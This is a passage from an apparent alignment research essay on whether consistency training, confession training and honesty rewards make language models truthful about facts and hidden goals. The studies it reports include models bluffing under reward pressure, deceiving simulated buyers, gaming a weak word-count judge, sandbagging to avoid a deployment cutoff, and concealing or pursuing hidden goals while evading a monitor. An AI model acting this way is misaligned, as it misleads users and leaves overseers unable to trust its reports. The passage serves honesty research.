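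"Bluffing" seems a fair word for what the models did, because they had not simply become confused. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activations to separate puzzles with valid conclusions from puzzles with invalid ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed copies of the model. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time, even though nearly all the copies' answers had become the bluff.

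This study trained and tested models on the same kind of question, with new items held out for testing, so it doesn't directly test whether honesty transfers from announcements. But it is relevant to whether honesty learned elsewhere would last. The models were almost perfectly honest on these questions before training, and a reward that slightly favoured bluffing was enough to undo that. Honesty that had transferred from announcements would probably be no harder to train away.

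A match bonus would not reduce this incentive. Suppose the agent earns an extra *m* for announcing its verdict and then giving it. If it says "I'm going to report this program as correct" and then does so, it earns *b* + *m*. If it announces "buggy" and then tries to prove it, it earns *pr* + *m* on average. The difference is still *b* − *pr*, because an agent that bluffs can also do what it announced and earn the bonus.

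Raising the reward for the honest verdict works only up to a point. When the ratio was 3, the two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74%, because they had learned to report bugs that were not there. Anyone who trains models to admit faults should therefore also count false admissions.

### Rewarding honest reports directly

A developer who wants truthful reports can reward them directly instead of relying on training for say-do consistency to produce them. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this with a model playing an estate agent. The agent knows a house's true features and tries to persuade a buyer, played by another model, to come to a showing.

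Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the buyer's beliefs about each feature with the truth, before and after the conversation. It can detect a seller who misleads without saying anything false, for instance by answering a question about the garage with praise for the driveway. It also correlated more strongly than four other measures, including a count of false statements, with people's ratings of how deceptive a dialogue was (0.79 against 0.61).

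The table gives some of the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. KTO and PPO are two training algorithms.

| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for task reward alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| PPO, against belief misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

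Abdulhai and colleagues report a 77.6% reduction in deception, comparing the last row with the chat version. The reduction is 74% when compared with the raw model, from which the training started. The researchers rescaled their measure to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, it was negative when the buyer ended up better informed. If the rescaling was linear, a score of 0.5 means that the buyer's beliefs were as accurate afterwards as before, so these percentages don't measure the share of lies removed.

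The task reward fell by about a quarter, to 0.40. Some of this loss may come from the training method rather than from greater honesty, since the KTO model, trained only to raise the task reward, also ended at 0.40. Training the model to imitate filtered dialogues reduced misalignment by 40% relative to the raw model without lowering the reward, but left more than twice as much misalignment as PPO did.

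The model trained on roughly 9,700 dialogue pairs about house showings, and the test used 2,400 held-out ones from the same task. The study measured other models on nutrition advice, charity appeals and bargaining, but it doesn't report how the trained model did on those tasks. It shows that training can make factual reports more honest despite a motive to mislead, provided the trainer has the list of true features, but not that the model would be honest about anything other than houses.

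Confession training does not need such a list. Barak, Wu and colleagues, who developed the method with others at OpenAI, explain it in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026). The model first does its task and receives a reward for it. It is then prompted to write a confession that states what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether its answer achieved it, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the task reward, so the model does not lose that reward by admitting that it cheated.

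The method therefore tries to remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. It will learn the trick, and then it has to write a confession. If the judge accepts a denial 50% of the time and an honest admission 90% of the time, the average reward for the confession is 0.5 for lying and 0.9 for honesty. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually get the higher reward, because the model can easily show how it cheated and the judge can easily check a specific admission.

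They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. In one example, the task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence of eleven words, and the judge became worse at spotting failures over the course of training. The same judge graded the confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. For the letter, the model wrote in its confession that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. The second result of Friedl and colleagues applies to the letters, where the judge's mistakes were easy to learn, but not to the confessions, because the judge could verify an admission once the model had pointed out the fault.

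Barak and colleagues then compared the model's confessions before and after training, using evaluations that were unlike the training tasks and that each targeted a different kind of bad behaviour. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the behaviour and report that this had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to report being unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

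The exception, which matters for the question about goals, was an evaluation that tested for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. The prompt said that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. Confessions on this evaluation seemed to get worse after training. Barak and colleagues read the failures and found mostly borderline cases, in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under 50%.

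The judge has the least evidence in cases like this. It can check an admitted wrong answer against the transcript, but the transcript contains nothing definite to check "I wanted to be deployed" against. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might confess honestly when asked about something but stay silent about anything nobody thought to ask. Confessions also fail more often when the model broke a rule because it was confused. These failures come from ignorance rather than dishonesty, but they leave the user just as badly informed.

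Here the test differed from the training in that it covered new kinds of misbehaviour. But in both, the model was asked to report what it had just done, and neither involved announcements of what it would do.

### From quiz mistakes to hidden goals

Training and test differ most in *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), which trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared in two conversations, one where the model answered correctly and one where it answered incorrectly. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the conversations mentioned goals, secrets or tools.

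The test used four tasks of 20 to 150 turns, each with an open goal. The researchers ran each task 20 times with an added hidden goal and 20 times without one. The system prompt stated the hidden goal and told the model to keep it confidential. One hidden goal was to book only American Airlines despite the cost, and another was to share a user's location with an outside email address indefinitely. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal and, if so, what it was.

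The yes-or-no answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of hidden goals that the model admitted and the share of its admissions that were correct. The untrained model never admitted a hidden goal, so it scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted a hidden goal in at most 1% of the runs that had none. Its answers also revealed 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model's answers revealed none.

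Two follow-up experiments suggest why this worked. In one, Li and colleagues separated the truth from what the model believed by using hard questions that it consistently got wrong, mostly with the same wrong answer. Training the model to confirm or deny its answers according to the truth produced almost no honesty about hidden goals, but training it to do so according to its own beliefs restored most of the effect. Learning to say what it believed apparently transferred to questions about its goals, as the argument for transfer requires.

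In the other, they placed errors in the conversation and trained the model only to admit them, not to make them. The model then revealed no details of its hidden goals on any task. For the training to make the model reveal its goals, the admissions had to concern falsehoods the model itself tended to produce.

This second finding is a problem for consistency training. An announcement is the model's own output, as the errors had to be. But a reward for matching actions to announcements never gives the model practice in admitting anything. A model that announces cooperation and then defects loses the bonus, but it is never asked whether it kept its word. It learns to avoid mismatches, whereas Li and colleagues' model learned to admit mistakes.

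The result also covers only hidden goals that were written in the prompt, which the model could report by reading. The model reported its hidden goal whether or not it had acted on it. A trained model could also report hidden goals from conversations that the untrained GPT-4.1 had produced, though less fully. A goal picked up in training isn't written anywhere in the conversation, and the model may not be able to describe it. Li and colleagues say their results might not extend to such goals.

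The instruction to keep the secret came from the system prompt, so a model that has become less obedient to system prompts will reveal more secrets without being more honest. When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt 72% of the time before training and 61% after. The researchers think this drop probably contributed but was not the main cause. That is plausible, since a fall of 11 points is small next to a rise from 0 to 0.98, but a test in which the model could be honest without disobeying would settle the question.

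Training changed only what the model said. It completed its hidden goals and evaded the monitor about as often as before.

### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to make its announcements and actions match and then tested whether its reports about facts and goals were truthful. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Several copies of one model could be trained for the same number of steps under different rewards, using games and tool tasks in which the agent announces a definite action.

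| Arm | Reward added to task success | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | What training for success alone does to honesty |
| Lottery | A random bonus, as frequent as the match bonus | Whether any extra reward has the same effect |
| Announcements | Match bonus that adjusts only announcements | The effect of learning to describe one's actions |
| Actions | Match bonus that adjusts only actions | The effect of learning to follow one's words |
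| Both | Match bonus that adjusts both | The effect of ordinary consistency training |
| Admissions | The same, plus a reward for saying truthfully afterwards whether the action matched | Whether the model needs practice in owning up |

The control matters because training for success can make a model less honest. If the control's reports became less truthful while those of the other arms did not change, consistency training would have protected honesty without improving it. Comparing the arms only with the original model would not reveal this. Each arm also needs several runs, because Bottman and Oblomkov found that near their threshold, runs that differed only in the random seed could have opposite outcomes.

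The factual test should give the agent a reason to lie about something it can see and its listener can't, such as the state of a house it is selling or the number of tests that failed. The agent should not have to announce what it will do. To separate lies from mistakes, the experimenter would first ask each trained model the same questions when nothing depended on the answer, and keep only those it got right. If a model gets 240 of 300 right, then answers 60 of those 240 falsely when it has a reason to lie, its lie rate is 25%. A rate of 24% in the consistency arms and 25% in the control would mean practically no transfer to factual honesty, even if the agents kept their promises. The experimenter should also vary the size of the reward for lying.

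For the goal test, the experimenter would give half of the models a hidden goal before consistency training, by training them on bookings that favour one hotel chain without mentioning the preference. The other half would train on ordinary bookings, so that the experimenter could detect false admissions. After consistency training, the experimenter would check that the first half still had the preference, then ask both groups what their choices depended on, in a setting where admitting a brand preference would lead to retraining.

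A model that doesn't mention the hotel chain may be hiding its preference or may be unable to describe it. The experimenter would therefore first ask each model about the preference when nothing was at stake, and count only those that could describe it. This might exclude many models, since they predict their own tendencies poorly. Training models on their own behaviour could help, since Karvonen and colleagues taught models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect them. This training would have to be the same in every arm, or it would obscure the effect of the match bonus. A second version of the experiment, with the goal written in the prompt, would allow a comparison with the work of Li and colleagues.

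Comparing the arms would then give evidence about each premise separately. If only the arms that adjusted announcements became more honest about facts, learning to describe one's actions would be the part of the training that transfers. If the arm that adjusted actions did equally well, learning to do what one announced would matter more than this argument implies. If honesty improved for facts but not for goals, a developer could trust the agent's reports of test results more than before but would still need another way to find out its goals.
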